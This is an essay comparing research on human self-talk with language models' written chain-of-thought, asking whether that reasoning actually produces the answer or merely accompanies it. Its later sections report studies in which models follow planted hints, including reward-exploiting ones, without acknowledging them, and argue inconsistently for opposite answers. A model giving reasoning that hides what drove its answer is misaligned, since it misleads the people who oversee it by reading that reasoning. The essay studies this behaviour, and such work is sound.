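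People also use words to keep in mind a rule they have had to work out themselves. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people discover by trial and error whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule then changes without warning. *The influence of articulatory suppression on the control of implicit sequence knowledge* reports that when Dunbar and Sussman gave this test to healthy adults, those who also had to repeat an irrelevant sound stuck to the old rule more often after the first change, while those who had to listen for tones did not.

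Self-talk can help even with tasks that don't seem to need words. In the Luria hand test, the examiner makes a series of hand movements and the person copies them in order. Psychologists have recommended the test for children with language difficulties because they thought it did not involve language. Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2018) gave it to adults. According to *Role of Inner Speech on Serial Recall in Children with ASD*, scores fell when people had to keep repeating a sound during the test, but not when they did a spatial task at the same time. Mitsuhashi and colleagues concluded that people memorise the movements by naming them, perhaps as "fist, edge, palm".

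### Planning in children and adults

Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough (2010) tested planning in children aged seven to ten with the Tower of London puzzle. Repeating a word had no effect when the children could start moving pieces straight away, but it lowered their scores, compared with tapping a foot, when they had to plan their moves in advance. Many children probably don't plan when they can start straight away, which would leave no planning for the repeated word to disrupt.

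The children who talked to themselves most when free to do so also showed the largest drop in performance when they had to repeat a word. This counts against the idea that private speech only accompanies planning, because on that view there is no particular reason for the talkative children's performance to drop more. But this is a correlation, and children who find the puzzle hard may both talk more and cope worse with any second task.

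The results for adults are less clear. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough cite one study in which adults needed more moves to finish such a puzzle while repeating a word, and an earlier one in which blocking speech made no difference. In a third study, people ran errands in a virtual building and had to change their plans halfway through. Repeating a word did not affect them, but calling out random numbers and tracking where sounds came from both did. Since moving pieces between pegs is a spatial task, adults may do much of it by picturing the moves. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough suggest that children use words to make up for a weaker memory for where things are.

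A recent experiment weakly supports the related idea that words matter most to people with weaker cognitive abilities. *The Effects of Cognitive Fatigue and Articulatory Suppression on Statistical Language Learning* (2026) tested how well people learn words from the statistical patterns in speech. Repeating an irrelevant sound made learning much worse in people with low scores on cognitive tests (by 0.9 standard deviations) but did not significantly affect those with high scores (0.24). However, this contrast appeared only when the researchers divided people into two groups. When they used everyone's actual score, they found no sign that lower scorers were affected more, so the result may depend on where they split the groups.

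### What suppression leaves open

Comparing suppression with tapping rules out distraction only if tapping takes about as much attention, which is hard to establish. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (2026) found that researchers use different sounds and rhythms for the repetition task and present it in different ways. Reciting the months takes more thought than saying "da", so two studies may reach different results because one used a more distracting task.

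Suppression also blocks both audible and silent speech, so it cannot show whether speaking aloud has any advantage over silent speech. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *The Neural Mechanisms of Private Speech in Second Language Learners' Oral Production*. They asked 64 Chinese women to plan a story in English from six comic-strip pictures and then tell it. Half of the women talked to themselves while planning and half did not. Each woman planned one story while free to talk. While planning a second, she had to keep quiet and wear a device that restricted her jaw, although she could presumably still talk to herself silently.

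The women who normally talked to themselves used about 306 words to tell their stories after planning freely and about 280 after planning in silence. The others showed no significant change. The number of wrong words did not differ significantly in either group, so talking aloud may have given the talkers more to say without making their English more correct.

Every woman did the free round first, so tiredness or boredom could explain the drop. But the other women did the rounds in the same order and showed no such drop, so tiredness or boredom would have had to affect only the talkers. A more likely problem is that people do worse when they have to give up a habit. Someone who always plans with a pen in her hand might do worse without it, even if she rarely writes anything down.

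### Giving people words

Researchers can also test self-talk by prompting it in people who would not otherwise use it. Keeney, Cannizzo and Flavell (1967) found children who did not repeat items to themselves during a memory task and briefly trained them to do so. Kohlberg and colleagues report that the trained children then remembered almost as much as children who had repeated the items all along. This is some of the clearest evidence that self-talk can improve performance, because these children were not using the strategy before the training. When the experimenters later let them choose, they stopped repeating the items, even though doing so had helped them.

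Words can also help young children switch rules. A typical three-year-old who has been sorting cards by colour will keep sorting by colour after an adult asks for shape instead. In experiments Winsler describes, children generally did better when they had to name the relevant feature as they sorted. The youngest children gained the most, probably because older children already name the feature silently.

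Whether self-talk helps depends on what people say. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough cite work in which people responded faster when they named the thing in front of them, but not when they named the response they had to make, such as "stop" or "go". *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool* (Fernyhough and Borghi, 2023) describes a study of elite basketball players who shot more accurately when they gave themselves instructions about the shot, but not when they encouraged themselves. If talking helped only by slowing people down or keeping them alert, encouragement should have worked about as well. However, Fernyhough and Borghi warn that researchers often tell people what to say to themselves without recording what they actually say.

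Kohlberg and colleagues describe experiments by Luria on children aged about two to four, in which one word meant "press the button" and another meant "don't press". Either word made the children press, whether an adult said it or they said it themselves. At this age, the sound of a word could trigger an action even though its meaning could not yet stop one. So speech can influence what someone does independently of its meaning.

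### Thinking aloud

The best evidence that audible talk is a by-product comes from studies in which people think aloud. Psychologists have long asked people to say what they are thinking as they solve a problem, because the recordings show how they solve it. The method would be misleading if talking changed how well people did, so many researchers have compared people who think aloud with people who work in silence.

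Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 such studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* The average correlation between thinking aloud and performing well was −0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. People who thought aloud tended to take longer. On this evidence, the spoken words accompany the thinking without improving it, which is similar to the view of children's self-talk that Piaget's critics accused him of holding.

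The usual reply is that the silent group were probably talking to themselves too. If a woman working out a bill silently says "twelve, carry the one", asking her to say it aloud adds only the sound. The think-aloud studies compare talking aloud with silence, in which inner speech can continue. The suppression studies compare people who are free to talk to themselves, aloud or silently, with people who are kept from doing either as far as possible. It can therefore be true both that people need the words for some tasks and that saying them aloud makes no difference.

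This reply is plausible, but it could easily be used to excuse any null result, since nobody can observe the inner speech it relies on. It can still be tested, because it predicts that people who seldom talk to themselves silently should gain more from thinking aloud than people who do it all the time. If the first group gained nothing even on tasks where suppression harms performance, the reply would look much weaker.

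Fox, Ericsson and Best also found that performance did improve when people had to explain or justify what they were doing, rather than just voice their thoughts. Explaining a move makes people look for a reason, and while looking they may notice a mistake. This shows that asking people for an explanation can change the thinking behind their answer. But the improvement may come from the extra time they spend on the problem rather than from putting their reasons into words. A fair test would give the silent group the same extra time and ask them to look for reasons without putting them into words, if people can do that.

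### When putting things into words does harm

An average effect near zero could also result from gains on some tasks and losses on others. *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, 1990) reported a large loss. People watched a film of a bank robbery, then either wrote a description of the robber's face or did something unrelated. Later, 38% of those who had described him picked him out correctly from a set of photographs, compared with 64% of the others.

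In 2014, a large group of laboratories repeated this experiment in two versions. When people wrote the description soon after the film and saw the photographs about twenty minutes later, describing the robber lowered correct choices by 4 percentage points. When they wrote the description twenty minutes after the film and saw the photographs immediately afterwards, the drop was 16 points. The effect is real, but it is usually smaller than in the original study and depends on timing. One explanation is that people start relying on their description, which leaves out most of what makes a face recognisable. Another is that struggling to describe the face makes them less confident, so they are more likely to say the robber isn't in the photographs.

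Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) reported a similar harmful effect on insight problems, in which the answer tends to come suddenly after a period of being stuck. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, people who had to think aloud solved fewer of these problems than people who worked silently, but did about as well on problems they could solve step by step. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) reached a different conclusion in *Verbalization and Problem Solving*, after giving 80 people both insight and ordinary problems, some verbal and some spatial. Thinking aloud did more harm on the spatial problems than on the verbal ones, whether or not they required insight. Many well-known insight puzzles involve shapes or arrangements of objects, so the earlier result may have been due more to the puzzles' spatial content than to their need for insight.

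These losses suggest that talk can affect thought. But in all of these studies, an experimenter asked people to put something into words. Without being asked, people might not try to describe a face, or might stop talking when it interfered, as the children in Fernyhough and Fradley's study apparently did on the hardest puzzles.

### Which tasks benefit

In *Verbal Interference Paradigms*, Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2023) reviewed 101 studies that blocked people's use of language during a task and included some kind of control. They left out research on children and patients. They concluded that silent speech probably helps people remember and sort things that have obvious names. It also seems to help when people can use it to remind themselves of a rule, to hold back a response, or as a workspace for tasks like mental arithmetic. They found less evidence that it helps with things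 that are hard to name, reasoning about fine visual detail, or working out what other people think.

Studies of children show a similar range. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe a study in which repeating a word had a strong effect on children's ability to hold information in mind while doing something else, a medium effect on switching between rules, and little effect on selective attention. Self-talk may also help with physical effort. Fernyhough and Borghi cite an experiment in which a verbal task disrupted cycling more than a visual one did, perhaps because cyclists talk themselves into carrying on.

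How much people depend on words also changes as they get better at a task, so it is risky to classify tasks permanently. Blocking speech disrupts children's planning on the tower puzzle more reliably than adults', and labels help three-year-olds with sorting games that older children manage unprompted. Neither result shows whether older people have stopped using words or now use them so quickly that the process is hard to disrupt.

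Mental arithmetic is probably the closest human case to a language model that writes out its steps. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two" to remember the first product while working out the second. If she has to recite the months at the same time, she may forget the sixty, even though she knows how to multiply. Spoken words fade from memory within a couple of seconds unless she repeats them, so much of her self-talk serves to retain numbers she could have written down.

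## The case that written reasoning helps a model reach the answer

On the scaffold reading, a language model uses its written reasoning to hold on to results it will need later, much as people use words in mental arithmetic. The best argument for this reading starts from the model's architecture, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence without writing anything down.

### How writing makes a longer calculation possible

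In a single forward pass, a model with L layers can carry out a chain of at most about L steps, each depending on the one before. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the chain, because every token still goes through the same L layers.

Writing tokens lengthens the chain of sequential steps a model can carry out. Each token becomes input for the next pass, so a model with L layers that writes T tokens can carry out a chain of about L × T steps. A model with 80 layers that writes 500 tokens could in principle carry out a calculation 40,000 steps long.

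Later passes can use the model's internal activations for earlier tokens as well as the words themselves. The software usually keeps these activations in a cache, and they can hold far more information than the words. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the activations for a single token consist of thousands of numbers. A model could therefore compute a result while writing "let me see" and use it later without the result appearing in the text.

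However, the cache alone cannot make the chain longer than L, because of the one-way flow through the layers that Korbak and colleagues describe. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that writing a result as a token resets the result's depth to zero. A row of dots could not carry a result this way, because the model would not be choosing what to write.

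This is a strong reason to expect word choice to matter on long problems, but the words need not mean what they seem to. In principle, a model could begin a sentence with "so" when a running total is even and "thus" when it is odd. Later steps could then use that information even though the text never states it.

### Five cups

Suppose that five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and someone makes six swaps. A model has to say which cup ends up second from the left. If it writes out the order after each swap, its reasoning looks like this:

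| Positions swapped | New order |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
| 3 and 5 | E C B A D |
| 2 and 4 | E A B C D |

The answer is A. To write each line, the model needs only the line above and the next swap. This takes the same small amount of work for the sixth swap as for the six-hundredth, so the number of layers hardly matters. The model's answer depends heavily on what it has written, so if someone changed the third swap's line to "C E D B A" and the model carried on from there, it would answer B.

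A model that has to answer at once must work out the combined effect of all the swaps within its layers. It could do this by merging neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, which doesn't require knowing what order the cups are in. The model could merge the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and the fifth with the sixth, all at the same time, and then merge the results. Six swaps take three rounds of merging and 1,000 swaps take only ten, whereas handling the swaps one after another would quickly use up the layers.

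The limit of L steps is therefore less restrictive than it sounds. A model with dozens of layers could in principle follow thousands of swaps without writing anything down. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed, and a model might never learn the shortcut.

Li and colleagues tested what models actually learn by training small transformers from scratch on a harder version of the cups problem, in which each move could rearrange all five items. Models that wrote no intermediate steps mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing randomly among five answers. Models that wrote the order after each move solved the task well.

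The second group did better because it had the earlier results available as text, and not just because its training data included all the correct intermediate orders. Li and colleagues tested this by training other models to predict the same intermediate orders while reading the moves, without letting them write the orders down and read them back. These models did much worse.

Results on other tasks fit the same explanation. Adding up a list of numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 7 is easy to do in parallel, and models with few layers managed it without writing out steps when the lists were fairly short. Writing helped most on problems whose steps probably have to be done in order, such as squaring a number repeatedly and keeping only the remainder each time. It also helped most in models with few layers, as we would expect if writing makes up for a lack of depth.

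These models learned from perfect reasoning that the researchers designed, in which every step was needed. A chatbot learns to reason from human writing and from rewards for right answers, so it may write steps it does not use.

### What mathematicians have proved

The cups example suggests a general rule, and several theorems make it precise. They describe what a transformer could compute as its input grows without limit while its number of layers stays fixed.

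A transformer without a chain of thought is much like an electronic circuit of fixed depth. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A MAJORITY gate outputs the value that most of its inputs have. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the field and finds that essentially all known results on these transformers tend to place them inside TC⁰.

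Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of written tokens, for an input of n tokens:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and they knew of no concrete problem where it helps |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise, including the cups problem |
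| Some power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that is some power of n |

They proved that a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. So for an input of 1,000 tokens, writing ten tokens adds almost nothing to what the transformer can compute, while writing 1,000 adds a lot.

Li and colleagues explain why such a short chain of thought adds little. If each token is a 0 or a 1, only about 1,000 ten-token texts are possible. A circuit could check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have written. A useful chain of thought therefore has to get longer as the problem gets longer.

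They also proved that a transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In their proof, the model writes the output of one gate at a time. It computes each output by looking up the two earlier outputs it needs and combining them.

Both proofs depend on idealised models. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a simplified form of attention, which spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects, and slightly change how the model rescales its activations. They also let the precision of the model's numbers grow slowly with the text's length. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed, as in real models, but allow a different transformer for each input length. These assumptions matter for the results on what transformers can do with a chain of thought, but Merrill and Sabharwal's upper limits hold without their changes to the architecture.

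The claim that transformers cannot solve the cups problem at every length without writing also depends on a conjecture, at least if their precision can grow. The cups problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The conjecture, which most computer scientists believe, is that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If the two classes are the same, a transformer might follow any number of swaps without writing anything down.

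The conjecture still appears to be open, even though AI systems proved many other results in the field in 2026. OpenAI released a catalogue of proofs, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which Fortnow introduced in *Open No More* (2026). It lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles mentions separating TC⁰ from NC¹. In November, Anthropic published a machine-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. But Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

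Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-precision transformer that writes no reasoning can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates. Mathematicians have known for decades that such circuits cannot tell whether a long string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. Since a transformer can solve this problem by writing a running tally, writing lets fixed-precision transformers solve more problems, and this conclusion does not depend on an unproven conjecture.

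The theorems show what text makes possible, but they do not show that any particular model uses it that way. They prove that suitable settings of the model's internal numbers exist, but training may never find them. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas a real question may be short enough for the layers to handle alone. The text in these proofs also looks nothing like an explanation. In Li and colleagues' proof, it is a string of 0s and 1s that would mean nothing to a reader who didn't know the circuit.

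### Joining facts that were never seen together

Written reasoning might also help on problems with few enough steps for the model's layers to carry out, if it connects things the model learned separately. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's pages on countries name their capitals, and its pages on cities describe their climates, but a page on a country rarely describes the climate of its capital. A model trained on these pages might not connect France directly with an oceanic climate. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use what it learned from the page on Paris.

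In mathematical terms, the model needs the probability of C given A, but has seen A only with B, and B only with C. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. For example, suppose that A makes B true with probability 0.9, and that C is true with probability 0.8 when B is true and 0.1 when it is false. The right answer is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A model that has never seen A and C together may just give the overall frequency of C, whatever that is.

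Prystawski and colleagues proved that going through the intermediate steps gives less biased estimates in a simple case, where the variables form a chain and the model is trained only on neighbouring pairs. They then tested the idea on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables that influenced one another. For each world, they trained a small transformer on a million samples. Each sample included only a cluster of closely related variables, and 25 pairs of variables never appeared together.

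When asked about these pairs directly, the models gave poor estimates, close to the overall frequencies. They did significantly better if they first generated values for the variables in between. When the models chose these variables themselves, they did almost as well overall as when the researchers chose for them. About 70% of the time, they chose a set that captured all of one variable's influence on the other.

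Generating the same number of irrelevant variables did not help. This is some of the best evidence for the scaffold reading over the extra-computation reading, because the irrelevant variables gave the models just as many additional tokens. Intermediate steps also did not help when the two variables had often appeared together in training, since the models' direct estimates were already almost perfect. Nor did they help when the clusters in the training data consisted of unrelated variables, because the models never learned reliable links that they could combine.

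In this experiment, the researchers averaged each reasoned estimate over ten runs because a single run often gave a poor estimate. In the example above, a model that happens to write "B is false" will put the probability of C at 0.1 instead of 0.73. An ordinary user usually sees just one chain of thought, so the advantage of reasoning may be smaller in practice when the intermediate steps are uncertain. Averaging should matter less for facts like the capital of France, where there is only one right step to write.

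The experiment also shows that a model can benefit from reasoning without needing it. Prystawski and colleagues trained another model on samples that showed nearly all the variables at once, including the pairs they had kept apart. It eventually learned to answer directly, but needed more than three times as much training to match the model that had seen small clusters and reasoned through them. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that reasoning may be useful to people because they also learn about the world in small, overlapping pieces.

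### Writing as a way to direct attention

In *Egocentric Speech in Children and Machines*, Gaskin uses Vygotsky's ideas to explain why writing helps language models. Vygotsky thought words help children control their own attention. In one of his experiments, four- and five-year-olds had to press a different key for each of several pictures. At first their fingers wavered between the keys, but this stopped once the researchers marked each key with a sign. Vygotsky thought the signs directed the children's choice.

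Transformers have a mechanism that is also called attention. For each token, the model weights every earlier token by how relevant it seems, then combines information from them in proportion to those weights. Later tokens can attend to every token the model has written. Gaskin concludes that a model can steer its own attention by writing. In the cups example, once the model has written "E C D A B", it can attend to that line and ignore the first four swaps.

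Gaskin compares this to a spider building a web. The threads the spider has already laid stay in place and guide the next one, so it does not have to remember the whole web.

The shared word "attention" can make children and transformers seem more alike than they are. A child can concentrate on only a few things at once, so a sign that picks out the right key saves her effort. A transformer can weigh thousands of tokens at once, and it more often fails because the result it needs is not yet among them. In the cups example, writing helps mainly by supplying that result. Gaskin presents the comparison as an analogy, to be judged by whether it is fruitful, and does not test it.

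The account does explain one otherwise puzzling result. Gaskin describes experiments by Wang and colleagues, who put worked examples containing invalid reasoning into the prompt. Models still achieved about 90% of their usual performance, as long as the examples were relevant to the question and their steps came in a sensible order. The examples may just have shown the models what kind of thing to write, and the models may then have written valid reasoning of their own, using patterns learned in training. The result therefore doesn't show that the content of a model's own reasoning hardly matters.

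### Words that other systems read

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner says he thinks a language model on its own is a poor candidate for a mind, because it lacks things like lasting memories and stable goals. He suggests using it as the inner speech of a larger system, where its words would coordinate separate parts for seeing, remembering and acting. He argues that language does something similar in people. For example, a child learning to tie her shoes may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which reminds her what to do next and what to look at.

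One of his examples is Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google. One part of the system describes the scene in words, another reports whether the last action worked, and a language model reads these reports and writes the next instruction. When researchers gave the robot a block that was too heavy to lift and hinted at the reason, the model proposed finding a lighter one.

In a system like this, the text clearly affects what happens, because the other parts act on it. If someone changed "pick up the yellow block" to "pick up the red block", the robot would pick up the red block. But this is closer to one person giving another instructions than to a child talking to herself, so it doesn't show that a language model's reasoning helps the model itself.

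Another of Buckner's examples, the Game of 24, is nearer to that question. A player has to combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, succeeded 7.3% of the time unaided and 74% of the time with a method called Tree of Thoughts. In this method, the model writes several possible next steps, judges which are promising, and continues from those. The written steps must matter, because the model judges and builds on them. But much of the improvement probably comes from trying many more possibilities, so the 74% doesn't measure the value of writing alone.

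### How much reasoning helps

The first well-known measurements came from Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. When they gave PaLM, a large Google model, eight worked examples that included the reasoning, its accuracy on school word problems rose from 18% to 57%. Gaskin notes that the gains were strongest in models with about 100 billion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

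Small models probably gained so little from written reasoning because they got too many of the steps wrong, just as Leontiev's coloured cards did little for children too young to know how to use them. Small models also have fewer layers than large ones, but that cannot explain the result, because a model with fewer layers should need the text more.

Sprague and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, studied a much wider range of tasks, combining results from more than 100 papers with their own tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Written reasoning helped a lot with mathematics and logic, but much less with other tasks. On a broad set of exam questions, models did almost as well when they answered directly, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

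The serial-depth argument predicts roughly this pattern. An equals sign usually signals a calculation, and later steps in a calculation tend to need the results of earlier ones, while a question about the date of a treaty usually involves no such steps. The pattern also resembles the human evidence, in which blocking self-talk harms mental arithmetic more than judgements about fine visual detail.

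Models trained to reason show a similar pattern. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it published scores for the same model with and without "extended thinking", a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. Extended thinking raised the model's score on a difficult high-school mathematics competition from 23% to 61%, but raised its score on exam questions in many languages only from 83% to 86%.

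These figures may understate or overstate how much the model needs its reasoning. Without extended thinking, the model could still write some working in its answer, which would make the gap too small. But a model that has learned to think at length may do unusually badly when it has to stop, as did the women in Jiang and colleagues' experiment who normally planned their stories aloud, and that would make the gap too large. A rise in accuracy also doesn't show whether the model benefited from what it wrote or just from the extra tokens.

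### When reasoning makes answers worse

Written reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six kinds of task on which people tend to do worse if they think too carefully or put their thoughts into words. Reasoning also made leading models significantly worse on three of these, and the results on the other three were mixed.

One of the three cases where reasoning hurt performance was recognising faces, where describing a face can also mislead people. In another, the models saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed them too. People often pick up such rules without being able to state them. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower on this task than GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning. Differences in the models' training may account for part of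 the gap, but Liu, Geng and colleagues also found that GPT-4o did worse when they asked it to reason.

If reasoning can make answers worse, the text is unlikely to be inert. On the by-product reading, the model has already settled on its answer, so writing some reasoning first should not change it. The extra-computation reading does not fit well either, because extra steps should rarely do harm if their content makes no difference. The scaffold reading explains the result easily, since a model that writes down a simple rule for the letter strings may then follow that rule even if its first impression was more accurate.

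A defender of the by-product reading could still argue that asking a model to reason changes the prompt, which could change the model's internal state, and so its answer, before it writes a word. The drop in accuracy would then be due to the request, not the text. To test this, researchers could keep the request the same and replace the model's reasoning with different reasoning of the same length. If the request alone caused the drop, the replacement would not affect accuracy.

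Longer reasoning also has more chances to go wrong. Suppose a model tracking the cups gets each new line right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will get all six lines right about 94% of the time, but it will get through 100 swaps without an error only about 37% of the time. Mistakes carry forward because the model relies on the text. If it had worked out the answer in its layers and the lines only accompanied it, a slip in line 40 would not affect the answer.

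## The case that written reasoning is a by-product

Written reasoning is more plausibly a by-product when a model's layers can handle the question alone. If a model cannot follow a long series of swaps within its layers, for example, it has no answer for its written reasoning to accompany. Supporters of the by-product view point to cases where the reasoning leaves out what swayed the answer, where researchers can cut or alter the reasoning without changing the answer, and where the model keeps writing after it has apparently settled on an answer.

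Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, distinguish reasoning as rationalisation from reasoning as computation. Reasoning is rationalisation if the model writes it after determining the answer and it plays no part in the decision. It is computation if the model uses it to reach the answer. In everyday use, "rationalisation" can also mean a reason that affects the decision. For example, a man might invent a respectable reason for buying a sports car, then buy it because the reason convinced him. Under the technical definition, his reason would be part of the computation even if it was dishonest.

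### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues provided some of the early evidence in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted biases in the prompt, for instance by making the answers follow a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an authority. These biases systematically shifted the models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models' reasoning did not mention them. If the right answer to every worked example was (A), a model might choose (A) for the new question and argue for it on other grounds.

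In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on two reasoning models, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more often to gain reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

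Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer. Leaving aside one kind of hint that only reordered the options, the other five kinds caused 10,276 switches. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash, a ByteDance model, to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

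DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found for it. Young thinks this is probably because the new hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and the online version of the model may have changed. The choice of judge certainly matters. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed the unclear cases to three other models:

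| Source of the hinted answer | Switches | Acknowledged (Claude) | Acknowledged (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

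The gap is probably large for the professor because the phrase search counts any mention of the professor's opinion, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. A model can easily mention that opinion and still present its answer as the result of its own analysis.

Some of the switches may also have been accidents. Each kind of hint was tested on 5,976 combinations of model and question, and reordering the options produced 186 switches although it named no answer. If a similar number of the 650 switches in the first row were accidents, the model would have had no influence from the hint to acknowledge in over a quarter of those cases.

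The results also depend on which text the researchers read. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but in only 28.6% of their final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Studies of commercial models are therefore harder to interpret, because developers may not show the full thinking. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave three such models medical questions with hints, and they followed wrong hints 74% to 85% of the time. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of the wrong-hint cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

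### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Everyday questions rarely contain planted hints, so these rates may be a poor guide to ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead used pairs of questions without hints, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so the right answers are no and yes.

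Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, reasoning correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no to the second question 126 times out of 200, although the correct answer was yes. In one of these answers it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, an objection it had not raised to the first question.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models on 4,834 such pairs, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short limit on its thinking. Such contradictions were therefore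 rare in the reasoning models, although the strict criteria will have missed milder cases.

The contradictions suggest that the model leaned towards yes or no before it found an argument. Arcuschin and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, and found that the lean was partly present before the reasoning began. But they do not claim to have settled whether the answer or the argument came first. Often a model gave different facts in its two answers, such as two release dates for the same film. It may have picked the date to suit its answer, or the new wording may have led it to recall a different date, from which it then reasoned correctly. In the second case the text would have helped produce the answer, as in the scaffold reading. Changing the date in the text and letting the model continue would help distinguish the two cases.

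### How an unmentioned hint can work through the text

Reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is an incomplete report of what caused the answer, but the hint may still have influenced the answer through the text. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects for the professor hint, which suggest this can happen. They also looked for traces of the hint inside each model while it was writing.

A model normally converts its activations into a probability for each possible next token only after the last layer. The logit lens applies this conversion to activations from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of which words they make likely. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to reasoning that never used words such as "Stanford" or "professor". Those words still ranked among the top five in at least one layer at positions near the word "answer", at turning points such as "however", and at the start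 of numbered steps. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, the signal was strongest between layers 20 and 25.

So the hint seems to have been active while the model built its argument, not only when it chose an option at the end. The logit lens cannot show that the model used this information, so the direct and indirect effects matter too. The direct effect was generally larger when the prompt's metadata stated the answer outright, as a defender of the by-product reading would expect. When black squares marked the suggested option, the indirect effect was generally larger, so the hint worked mostly through reasoning that did not mention it.

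In Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely. The reasoning did affect the answer, but it would mislead anyone who assumed that reasoning always supports the model's final answer.

*Thought Branches* (2025) found much the same influence by moving text between prompts. The experiment used reasoning that a hint had biased but that never mentioned the hint, and added it sentence by sentence to the same question without the hint. The more of this reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence was decisive. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, was 30% less common when the prompt contained a hint. A hint can therefore bias many small choices, such as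 which fact to recall and whether to recheck a step, without any one sentence looking wrong.

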